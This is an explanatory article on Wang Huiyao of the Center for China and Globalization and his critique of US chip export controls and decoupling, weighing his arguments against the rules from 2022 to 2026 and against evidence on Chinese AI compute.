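# Wang Huiyao's critique of US chip export controls and technology decoupling

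## Who is Wang Huiyao, and which US measures does he oppose?

Wang Huiyao, also known as Henry Wang, is the founder and president of the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a think tank in Beijing. He publicly criticises the semiconductor export controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence for it. Wang also opposes decoupling, the deliberate separation of two countries' economies or technology supply chains. The controls have changed often since 2022 and have not always become stricter, so an objection to "the chip controls" can refer to different rules depending on when it was made.

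### A career between China and the West

Wang was born in Hangzhou in 1958 and entered university when China restored its entrance examination in 1977. He worked for a couple of years as an official in the foreign trade ministry, then moved to Canada, where he earned an MBA at the University of Windsor. He went on to doctoral study at Western Ontario and Manchester. He represented the Quebec government as a trade official in Hong Kong and held senior posts at the engineering companies SNC-Lavalin and AMEC-Agra. In 2008 he and Mable Miao Lu founded the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), which works on migration, trade, investment and foreign relations. CCG's *About Us* lists nearly 100 researchers and staff.

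In 2015 Premier Li Keqiang appointed Wang a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. The post is advisory. He has also been honorary vice chairman of a trade association under the commerce ministry, and he sits on the central committee of the Jiusan Society, one of the eight minor parties that China permits under Communist Party leadership.

Abroad, he is known mostly for explaining China. He has written for *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *South China Morning Post*, held fellowships at Harvard and the Brookings Institution, and appeared at the Munich Security Conference. He favours "Track II" diplomacy, talks between scholars and former officials who don't formally represent their governments. *The Economist* called him "something of a go-between" for ministries, Chinese entrepreneurs and foreign embassies. He still gives interviews to foreign media. Reletter's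 *CCG Update*, an index of the think tank's newsletter, lists one with the Associated Press ahead of the November 2026 summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen.

### How independent is CCG?

CCG calls itself independent, but its critics doubt this, chiefly because of Wang's links to the united front, the Communist Party's work with groups outside the party. *The party speaks for you* (The Strategist, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2020) describes a network of party and state agencies that co-opts representatives of business, science, religious and minority groups, in China and overseas, and claims to speak for them. The party's United Front Work Department is in charge of this work.

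Wang has been a director of the China Overseas Friendship Association and a vice chairman of the Western Returned Scholars Association (WRSA), an organisation for Chinese people who studied abroad. The department has authority over both bodies, and Wang once sat on its advisory board.

The matter became public in Washington in May 2018. The Wilson Center, a research institute there, had invited Wang to a panel on Chinese influence operations, and Senator Marco Rubio wrote to ask that it disclose his affiliation with the department. Wang never confirmed his attendance and visited other American institutions instead, including the Council on Foreign Relations and the Heritage Foundation. Two days after the panel's date, Jonas Parello-Plesner, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, published the article *Raising the Red Flag* (Parello-Plesner, 2018). Its subtitle, "The Curious Case of Mr.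 Wang and the United Front", gave the affair its name. But Wang visited the Wilson Center the next year and spoke on a panel there by video in 2020.

CCG has responded to some of this, saying that its money comes mainly from private and corporate donors, not the government, and that Wang held an advisory seat on the WRSA's council but was never employed there. Carleton University's *Henry Wang* lists him as the association's vice chairman, as did a 2018 CCG statement. Both descriptions could be accurate if the title was honorary, though "advisory" understates the role.

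Accounts of CCG's origins conflict. USC U.S.-China Institute's *Western Returned Scholars Association delegation visits USCI* describes the WRSA as government-affiliated and as the creator of CCG. A 2015 CCG press release named a WRSA committee as one of CCG's initiators. In 2023 CCG denied that the association had founded, run or financed it. CCG said the earlier statement was incorrect, and that its staff had claimed the most respectable connection available because private think tanks face stringent legal requirements in China. That may well be true, but CCG was also admitting that it had misdescribed its origins when doing so was useful, which is a reason to seek outside confirmation of what it says about itself.

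The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, described CCG in 2024 as private and not officially affiliated with the government. But CCG belongs to a think-tank alliance that the party's International Department coordinates to support the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

Defenders could also cite the abuse that Wang and CCG have taken from Chinese nationalists as evidence that they are independent of the government, but much of that evidence is weak. In 2020 nationalists called Wang a traitor for supporting a plan to ease permanent residence for foreigners, which the justice ministry had drafted. In 2025 they attacked CCG for praising a new government visa for young scientists. A 2021 episode is stronger evidence, because posts about a CCG event began to disappear from Chinese social media after scholars there criticised China's external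 propaganda.

So Wang is an insider who is allowed to talk to foreigners, and his position gives him reasons not to stray far from Beijing's interests. That doesn't make him a government spokesman or settle whether his arguments about chips are right.

### What the chips do, and why the machines matter too

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training the model (adjusting those numbers) and running it both consist mostly of multiplying grids of numbers together. An advanced AI chip is a processor built for this multiplication. Nvidia's H200, for example, has thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel, fast memory beside them to supply them with data, and fast links to neighbouring chips.

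At its peak, an H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second. A training run of 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of the leading models of 2023, would take a single H200 around 800 years at 40 percent of its peak speed. Ten thousand of them would take about a month. Running a finished model also takes many chips. The parameters alone of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, fill the memory of about fifteen H200s. This is why compute, the total computing power available to train and run models, is important. It depends on both the quality and the number of chips.

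US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × the bit length of the numbers in those operations

An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,400.

Chipmaking equipment falls under separate rules because it offers another route to the same computing power. A country that cannot buy good chips can try to make them, but it needs tools for printing, etching and inspecting circuits a few billionths of a metre across. Restricting chip sales limits what Chinese companies can buy this year. Equipment restrictions take some years to affect what Chinese factories can produce, but they bear directly on self-reliance, China's policy of replacing foreign technology with its own. Nvidia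 designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Taiwan, while much of the key equipment comes from Dutch and Japanese firms. The US foreign direct product rules extend US licensing to many products made abroad with US technology.

### "Small yard, high fence"

The Biden administration described its policy as "small yard, high fence". The phrase had circulated among technology policy analysts since at least 2018, when Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America argued for the approach as an alternative to broad restrictions on China. The yard is the set of technologies that the government protects, which should be limited to a few with serious military or intelligence uses. The fence is the protection around them, which should be high, with few exceptions. Everything else stays open to ordinary trade. The slogan was meant partly as a promise of restraint, and Jake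 Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used it that way when he denied that Washington wanted a technology blockade.

In September 2022, Sullivan also dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies. He said the United States should instead "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that Commerce Department officials quoted those words when they briefed the public on the first chip rules a month later. A small yard limits how many technologies the government restricts, but this goal has no obvious stopping point, and each time Chinese firms find a way around a rule, the government has a reason to add another.

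### The rules from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, announced the first rules. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says the rules aim to restrict China's ability "to both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips with military applications. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, one part of the package covered advanced chips and supercomputers and took effect on 21 October, and the other covered manufacturing items and certain uses in chip production. BIS also restricted what US persons could do to support advanced chipmaking in China, even where no American product was involved.

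The original chip rule applied only to processors that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling. In October 2023, a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test and adding a measure of performance per unit of chip area. A companion rule covered more kinds of equipment and extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The bureau also asked for public comment on companies that rent out computing power over the internet, an issue it did not resolve for another three years.

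In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on. It also added 140 companies and other organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List, a register of buyers whose purchases require a special licence.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the 2023 US export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

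In December 2025 President Trump went much further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent cut of the sales. In January 2026, BIS changed its licensing policy to consider H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the 25 percent as a tariff charged when the chips, made in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

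The newest rule (November 2026) concerns chips that never enter China. Before it, a Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre, and US law barely covered this. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

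The US Bureau of Industry and Security filed its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant compute at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, are exempt.

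The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to buyers or countries not allowed to have them. US-headquartered companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

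In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). But under the bureau's own position since 2009, much of what it calls circumvention was legal, and Morrison Foerster describes its claims about the status of earlier data-centre deals as contestable. The rule is better understood as extending the controls from where a chip is to who uses it.

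### What is in force in December 2026

Exporting advanced AI chips to China, including Hong Kong, still requires a US licence. BIS judges H200 applications case by case, but the January easing did not extend to Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips. The separate equipment controls continue. Data centres abroad that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January.

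Beijing now also restricts imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived. China let in the first deliveries in August under import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US was thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

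AsiaOne reported that by November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. Since US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, those chips had presumably cleared the American controls. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. She did not say why shipments had stopped or whether sales would resume.

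## What does Wang say is wrong with the controls and with decoupling?

Wang mostly argues against the whole US effort to contain China, in which he includes tariffs, sanctions and military alliances, rather than against the chip controls specifically. Between April 2024 and May 2026 he made this case in three newspaper columns, an interview, two appearances at the Munich Security Conference and a comment on President Trump's visit to Beijing. None of the columns mentions chips. In the interview he named AI chips once, as an example in a list, while talking about tariffs. Readers therefore have to infer what his general arguments imply for the October 2022 controls, and some of those arguments apply to chips much better than others.

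### Why he expects US pressure to fail

The remark about AI chips comes from The Wire China's *Henry Huiyao Wang on How China Views the Trade War* (2025), an interview published in May 2025, the month after Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs. The interviewer asked what China would do if other countries raised tariffs against it too. Wang's answer went roughly like this:

1. Most countries won't join the United States. Southeast Asian economies, for example, depend too much on trade with China to pick a side.
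2. If Washington tries to force them, it will lose market share in those countries and China will gain it.
3. The pressure may therefore slow China a bit in the short run, but not in the long run. Wang said this was happening "in every field: in AI chips, in green cars, in solar panels".
4. So the policy hurts American businesses and benefits China.

This argument is reasonable for cars and solar panels, because when tariffs limit what Chinese companies can sell to Americans, those companies can look for other customers. But China is a buyer of advanced AI chips, and export controls limit what it can get. More trade with Malaysia or Brazil doesn't give Chinese companies a substitute for an Nvidia H200.

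To reach the same conclusion about the chip controls, Wang would also have to assume that Chinese companies can make good enough chips themselves before the shortage does lasting damage. Many critics of the controls argue this. Wang may have had it in mind when he put AI chips on his list, but he didn't say so in the interview.

He also points to China's economic growth. In a February 2025 conversation in Munich with Graham Allison, a Harvard professor and former US defence official, he said that China was still growing at 5 percent after eight years of containment by two administrations. The newsletter Pekingnology published the transcript as *Graham Allison & Henry Huiyao Wang on Escaping Thucydides's Trap*. He repeated the point in a newspaper column the next month. The growth figure suggests that US pressure hasn't crippled the economy, but it is weak evidence about the chip controls,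 which cover a small number of products. China could grow at 5 percent whether or not the controls kept high-end chips from its military.

### Business ties as a reason to keep the peace

Wang mainly argues that the two countries have a lot to lose. At Munich he said, citing Chinese statistics, that 73,000 American companies were earning $1.2 trillion a year in China. The following month, in a column for the *South China Morning Post* titled *The US-China Thucydides Trap is by no means a foregone conclusion*, he put the number of companies at over 70,000 and their annual sales at $600 billion. He didn't explain why the second sum was half the first.

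Even $600 billion is a lot of business, but neither figure measures what the chip controls cost, because most of these companies sell nothing the controls cover. Wang's favourite examples are Tesla, which builds cars in Shanghai, and Apple, which has most of its phones assembled in China. Both could keep operating there under strict chip controls. His figures are better evidence against full decoupling, which would break up those businesses too.

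Wang also argues that these business ties can reduce the risk of war. He relies on Allison's idea of the "Thucydides Trap", named after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Allison studied 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Allison attributes about 75 to 80 percent of the outcome to structural forces and the rest to human choice. Wang published a book of dialogues with Allison in March 2024. His *China Daily* column about the book, *A path beyond the Thucydides trap for China, US* (Wang, 2024), repeated Allison's comparison of the two countries to conjoined twins, who must "coexist or perish".

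Wang argues that rivalry makes war likely, and that trade and investment give both governments a reason to avoid it. It would follow that decoupling makes war more likely, though he implies this more than he states it. The history he cites fits this argument poorly. In the March 2025 column he wrote that Britain and Germany avoided military conflict in the 1890s through economic competition, and that trade had once steadied relations among the European powers. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 while they were still major trading partners, and Allison counts their case among his 12 wars. Trade may give countries more to lose from a war without preventing one. Its effect also depends on what is traded, because a government that fears a war has a reason not to sell the other side goods that would help it fight.

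### National security as an "elastic" category

Wang's complaint about national security fits the chip controls better. In May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing, he wrote in *Henry Huiyao Wang on building mechanisms for managed interdependence* that "national security" had become "an elastic and vague category". He was writing about investment, and argued that Washington shouldn't turn away a Chinese company that builds a factory in the United States, employs Americans and obeys US law. He also accepted that the United States would still have security concerns in certain sectors.

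Wang had made a broader version of this argument in February 2026 at CCG's own event in Munich. In the transcript published by CCG (2026), he says that a "security-first obsession" is replacing the older principle of efficiency in world supply chains. Each country tries to secure its own link in the chain, he said, and together they create "a chasm that threatens us all". He applied the same reasoning to military spending in his conversation with Allison, saying that American alliances around China make it feel insecure and drive up its defence budget.

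This is a problem for a US policy that aims for the largest possible lead in advanced chips. Technology policy analyst Paul Triolo makes the case in more detail in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, where he argues that the yard of restricted technologies has gradually widened from a narrow set of critical ones to large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries.

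But a vague boundary is a reason to clarify it, not necessarily to remove it. The chip rules are also more exact than Wang's phrase suggests, since they set numerical limits on measures such as a chip's total processing performance. The reasoning for changing those limits is elastic, though. Washington considered the H200 too dangerous to sell to China in November 2025, but allowed its sale a month later in return for a quarter of the revenue. Wang could have used that example against Washington, but he leaves it out of his May 2026 comment.

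### What he proposes instead

Wang calls his alternative "managed interdependence". His May 2026 comment mainly proposes two permanent US-China bodies. A trade board would identify goods that both countries gain from exchanging, set priorities for imports and exports, and try to settle recurring disputes before they grow. An investment board would tell companies which investments are welcome and which sectors need special scrutiny. He also wants the two governments to talk regularly about military matters and the risks of AI.

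Wang wrote that China can buy more "non-sensitive" American goods, and he named farm products, energy and aerospace products. He didn't include chips or ask Washington to lift the chip controls. By specifying "non-sensitive" goods, he accepted that some others would stay off the list. A trade board of this kind could work alongside controls on a small set of technologies, provided that both sides knew which ones were covered. It would have more trouble with an aim as open-ended as keeping the largest possible lead.

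Wang also wants Chinese companies to invest more in the United States, as Japanese companies did in the 1980s. He told Allison that the battery maker CATL wanted to build there and that Fuyao Glass had already invested $1 billion. When The Wire China asked whether Chinese companies would transfer technology to Western partners, he said he thought they would, because Chinese companies are business-minded and want to capture a big market. At Munich in 2026 he asked for early warnings of supply risks and better aligned rules, so that critical minerals and technologies don't become "triggers for conflict". He didn't say who would write these rules or what would happen to a government that broke them.

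### From warning to confidence

Wang's tone changed more than his arguments did. In the spring of 2024 he wrote chiefly about danger and shared duty. In a May column for the *South China Morning Post*, *Stakes have never been higher for US-China cooperation*, he asked the two powers to work together on wars, climate change and AI, and to look beyond their own national security interests. By early 2025 he was stressing that China had withstood the pressure.

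The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models at a much lower reported cost, and many commentators took it as a sign that the chip controls had failed. Wang's column two months later doesn't mention R1. When he brought up DeepSeek in the May interview, he was answering a question about consumer spending and cited it as one of several signs that the Chinese economy was recovering.

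Trump's return to office seems to have mattered more to him. Wang described Trump as a businessman who cared more about deals than ideology, and he hoped for new agreements on trade, investment and technology. In May 2026, after ten days of meetings in the United States, he said, "The age of decoupling is ending." His evidence was that trade had held up, that American companies still saw China as indispensable, and that neither country could force the other to submit.

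That was premature, at least for chips. Six months later, Washington extended its controls again, while Beijing was keeping most of the H200s out of the mainland. Two countries can keep trading large quantities of soybeans and aircraft while separating their supplies of advanced chips.

### How close is he to Beijing's position?

The Chinese government has attacked the controls directly from the start. On 8 October 2022, the day after the first rules came out, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. She added that the rules would also hurt American companies and would not stop China's progress. Beijing Review (2024) reports that in February 2024 she said "small yard and high fence" would not stop Chinese innovation or help US companies.

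Officials have kept to these points since. When Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025, Beijing responded by restating its objection to politicising trade and technology, as Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* describes. In March 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi compared economic and technological decoupling to putting out a fire with kindling, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Pushing economic and technological decoupling will only get one burned* (2026). In June 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson urged Washington to "correct its wrong practices", as quoted in the state news agency Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

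The language was even harsher after the November 2026 rule on remote access. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accuses the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far and of "long-arm jurisdiction", or applying its laws to dealings in other countries. He also says the rule breaks understandings between the two governments, and that China will take "necessary steps" to protect its interests.

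Like Beijing, Wang thinks that the United States stretches the concept of national security, and that its pressure won't hold China back but will hurt American business. He quotes President Xi and Wang Yi with approval, and none of his columns from 2024 and 2025 criticises a Chinese policy. But while China's ministries demand that Washington withdraw its measures, Wang proposes bodies in which the two sides would bargain over them, and he grants that some American security concerns will remain. He also suggests steps China could take, such as buying more American goods and letting American visitors in without a visa. His proposals are easier for an American official to discuss, and he asks for less on chips than Beijing does.

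### The charge of double standards

Critics of Beijing's position, and by extension of Wang's, say that China does the same things. It wanted to depend less on foreign chips long before October 2022. Caixin Global's *China's chip strategy for the AI era* (2025) dates the turn to self-reliance to 1999 and says that China sped it up from 2018, when US pressure increased. *Made in China 2025*, a 2015 industrial plan, aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and materials within ten years. So the 2022 controls can't have caused the policy, although they may have made it more urgent. In Wang's defence, Caixin Global's account also describes US restrictions when China's chip industry began and again in 2018, which makes the drive for self-reliance look partly like a precaution that proved justified.

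China's restrictions on its own exports are harder to explain away. China requires licences to export several minerals that foreign manufacturers need, including gallium, graphite and rare earths. Sinica's *Trivium Weekly Recap* describes these controls as retaliatory weapons in the technology war with Washington, and notes that China has a separate, less visible system for controlling technology exports. In October 2025 Beijing announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This closely resembles the "long-arm jurisdiction" that Guo condemned a year later. After Xi and Trump met in Busan, South Korea, Beijing suspended the new rules for a year.

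China's technology controls are also hard to reconcile with Wang's assurance that Chinese companies will share what they know. Two months after he gave it, Beijing restricted exports of technology for making battery cathode materials, an industry in which China leads the world. A draft dated 16 October 2026 would also restrict 23 AI technologies.

Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations and a former US trade representative, put the objection to Wang at the February 2026 event. Froman granted that US export controls might look to China like an attempt to turn mutual dependence into a weapon. But he said that China's worldwide licensing of critical minerals was the same thing and had woken up much of the world. He added that China had long tried to avoid depending on other countries while making them depend on it.

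Wang replied "Exactly", and said the task was to get past "the perceptions on both sides" that each was being restricted and put under pressure. He neither defended nor criticised the mineral controls. Calling the problem one of perceptions understates it, since a factory that stops because it can't get a rare earth licence faces a real restriction, as does a laboratory that can't buy an H200.

Wang's opening remarks a few minutes earlier contained a better answer. He had said that countries should not turn "critical minerals and technologies" into weapons, and had cited Xi's call to end the cycle of mutual sanctions. That principle covers China's strongest means of pressure as well as America's, so it condemns both governments if applied evenly, but Wang has not applied it to Beijing by name. Three months later he counted China's ability to "retaliate when necessary" among the reasons neither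 side could coerce the other. One can hold both views, as a supporter of arms control can value deterrence until there is a treaty, but then the mineral controls are bargaining chips that China should be ready to give up.

The double standard weakens Wang's appeal to fairness much more than his practical case. If the chip controls deprive American companies of their market without holding China back, they are bad policy for the United States, whatever Beijing does with its rare earths.

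## Does the evidence favour Wang's case or the US case for the controls?

The evidence favours the US case on hardware. Chinese companies produce far less computing power than Nvidia, and they probably won't catch up before 2030. The evidence on AI models is much less clear, because the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months. Wang predicted that US pressure would slow China slightly in the short run but not in the long run. Both findings are consistent with that prediction if the long run covers enough years.

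### The case for a large lead

Chris McGuire's *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee that November, defends in detail Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead in advanced chips. McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and is now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that the best US AI chips were five times better than China's best, and that manufacturers produced them in much greater numbers.

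McGuire argued that this lead has military value because armed forces use advanced chips in autonomous weapons and to simulate nuclear and hypersonic weapons. But Washington can only withhold chips that China can't make, so in his view the controls depend on chipmaking equipment. Five American, Dutch and Japanese firms hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for this equipment. He estimated that a Chinese factory using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004.

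McGuire argued that the controls work, citing the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Netherlands has kept these machines out of China since 2019 at Washington's request, and China still couldn't make 5-nanometre chips without them. He also thought the controls were too weak, because Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell some older lithography machines to China and could also repair tools inside its advanced factories.

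McGuire was defending policies he had helped to develop, and he listed military uses in his testimony without showing how much any of them depends on the restricted chips. His concern also went well beyond weapons, to leadership in AI, quantum computing and robotics. Wang objects to this breadth when he calls national security an elastic category.

### Critics who want the same lead

Some American critics agree with Wang that the controls will strengthen Chinese industry, but unlike him they want the United States to stay ahead. *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (Brookings, 2025) argues that a shortage of American chips sends Chinese buyers to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and gives Huawei more reason to invest. Huawei also sells phones and network equipment across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its chips came close to Nvidia's,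 customers there might choose Huawei for their data centres too. The paper's remedy is to sell China highly capable chips, but not the best ones.

Paul Triolo makes a different complaint, that the "yard" of products Washington restricts keeps widening. His complaint would stand even if the controls on a few top chips worked perfectly.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, lobbied Washington to loosen the limits, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). In 2025 he said China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. McGuire called this "patently false" in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a podcast interview. He suggested that American companies had a motive to exaggerate the quality of Chinese chips, because doing so could win them sales once Washington was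 willing to approve chips slightly better than China's best. Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't prove Huang wrong, but the production figures make his claim very hard to defend.

### Performance multiplied by numbers

A country's chip production can be compared with another's by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, did this for the research group Epoch AI. They estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about one-seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300. If one B300 counts as one unit, and every chip is the company's flagship, the sums are:

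Nvidia: 6,000,000 × 1 = 6,000,000 units

Huawei: 1,500,000 × 1/7 ≈ 214,000 units

Nvidia's output is 28 times Huawei's on these rounded figures, and Somala and Bye put it at roughly 25 times. But a Chinese company doesn't need to match all of Nvidia's production to train one good model. It needs about seven Ascends for each B300 that a competitor uses, and whether Huawei can supply them depends on the size of the project.

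| B300s to match | Ascend 950s needed | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70,000 | about 5 percent |
| 100,000 | 700,000 | almost half |
| 1,000,000 | 7,000,000 | nearly five years' worth |
| 6,000,000 (Nvidia's 2026 output) | 42,000,000 | 28 years' worth |

So Huawei could equip a few large projects, but it couldn't supply an industry the size of America's. The table also leaves out the output lost when chips working on one task wait for data from each other. McGuire told ChinaTalk that he and his colleagues left this out too when they did the same analysis in government, because they expected Chinese engineers to solve the problem. If Huawei's larger groups of chips lost 30 percent of their output this way compared with Nvidia's, Huawei would need ten Ascends to match each B300.

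Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same work. China can meet that extra demand more easily than most countries, and Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that its power build-out could help it narrow the gap. But the extra electricity is useful only if China has chips to run on it.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales record to work out which chips the site probably holds. Their estimate was about 113,000 older Ascends, equal to some 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, with a wide range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the biggest AI data centres in China, yet it has about 7 percent of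 the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

These figures weaken the military argument for the controls, because a weapons laboratory may need thousands of chips rather than millions, and Beijing can give its armed forces priority for the chips Huawei makes. The controls are therefore better suited to limiting China's total compute than to keeping chips from its military. Defenders of the controls can reply that armies will increasingly rely on general-purpose AI from commercial companies, in which case total compute matters for defence as well.

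### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies have more compute than Huawei can supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China. This gap of about seven to one is much narrower than the gap in production, presumably because Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips, legally and illegally.

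They also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By Somala and Bye's figures, Huawei's whole 2026 output is worth roughly 750,000 H100s. The comparison is rough, but rented machines may matter to Chinese AI about as much as a year of Huawei's production. The 2027 forecast dates from October 2026, before Washington's new rule on remote access. Renting was mostly legal until that rule.

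The illegal diversion of chips is a separate matter, and the most prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore accused of sending restricted Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. On 16 November 2026 the US government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

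No authority has publicly established that Megaspeed sent chips to China. In February 2026, Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed any offence, although they believed she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) notes that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of chip exports to China, and it has since hired a law firm to count its chips.

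Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the date Nvidia says it cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). This raises questions about whether Nvidia can control its resellers, but it doesn't prove that the chips later went to China. The reports about Huang don't prove it either. He resigned on 12 November after news stories linked him to the former Megaspeed executive and alleged a Chinese intelligence effort. China denies the allegation, and neither Washington nor Singapore has confirmed that he was a target.

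Other cases suggest that diversion is a wider problem. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office, alleging that they smuggled semiconductors worth billions of dollars. In a separate case over AI servers, Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) lists fraud and money-laundering charges. Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) covers other buyers the controls should have stopped. But charges aren't convictions, and these cases don't show how many chips China has received in total.

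### Have the controls backfired?

A policy meant to limit China's compute backfires if it leaves China with more than it would otherwise have had. Huawei's history is evidence that this hasn't happened so far. McGuire told ChinaTalk that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced it. Then the US cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the next one was substantially worse. The cut-off came before the October 2022 rules, but the before-and-after comparison is still useful because Huawei already had good designers and lost access to the best factories.

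Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and total compute. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and Chinese replacements for the banned lithography machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. Huawei can instead make bigger chips, use simpler number formats, and stack layers of circuits. The stacked layers should reach its Ascend chips in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to introduce its own.

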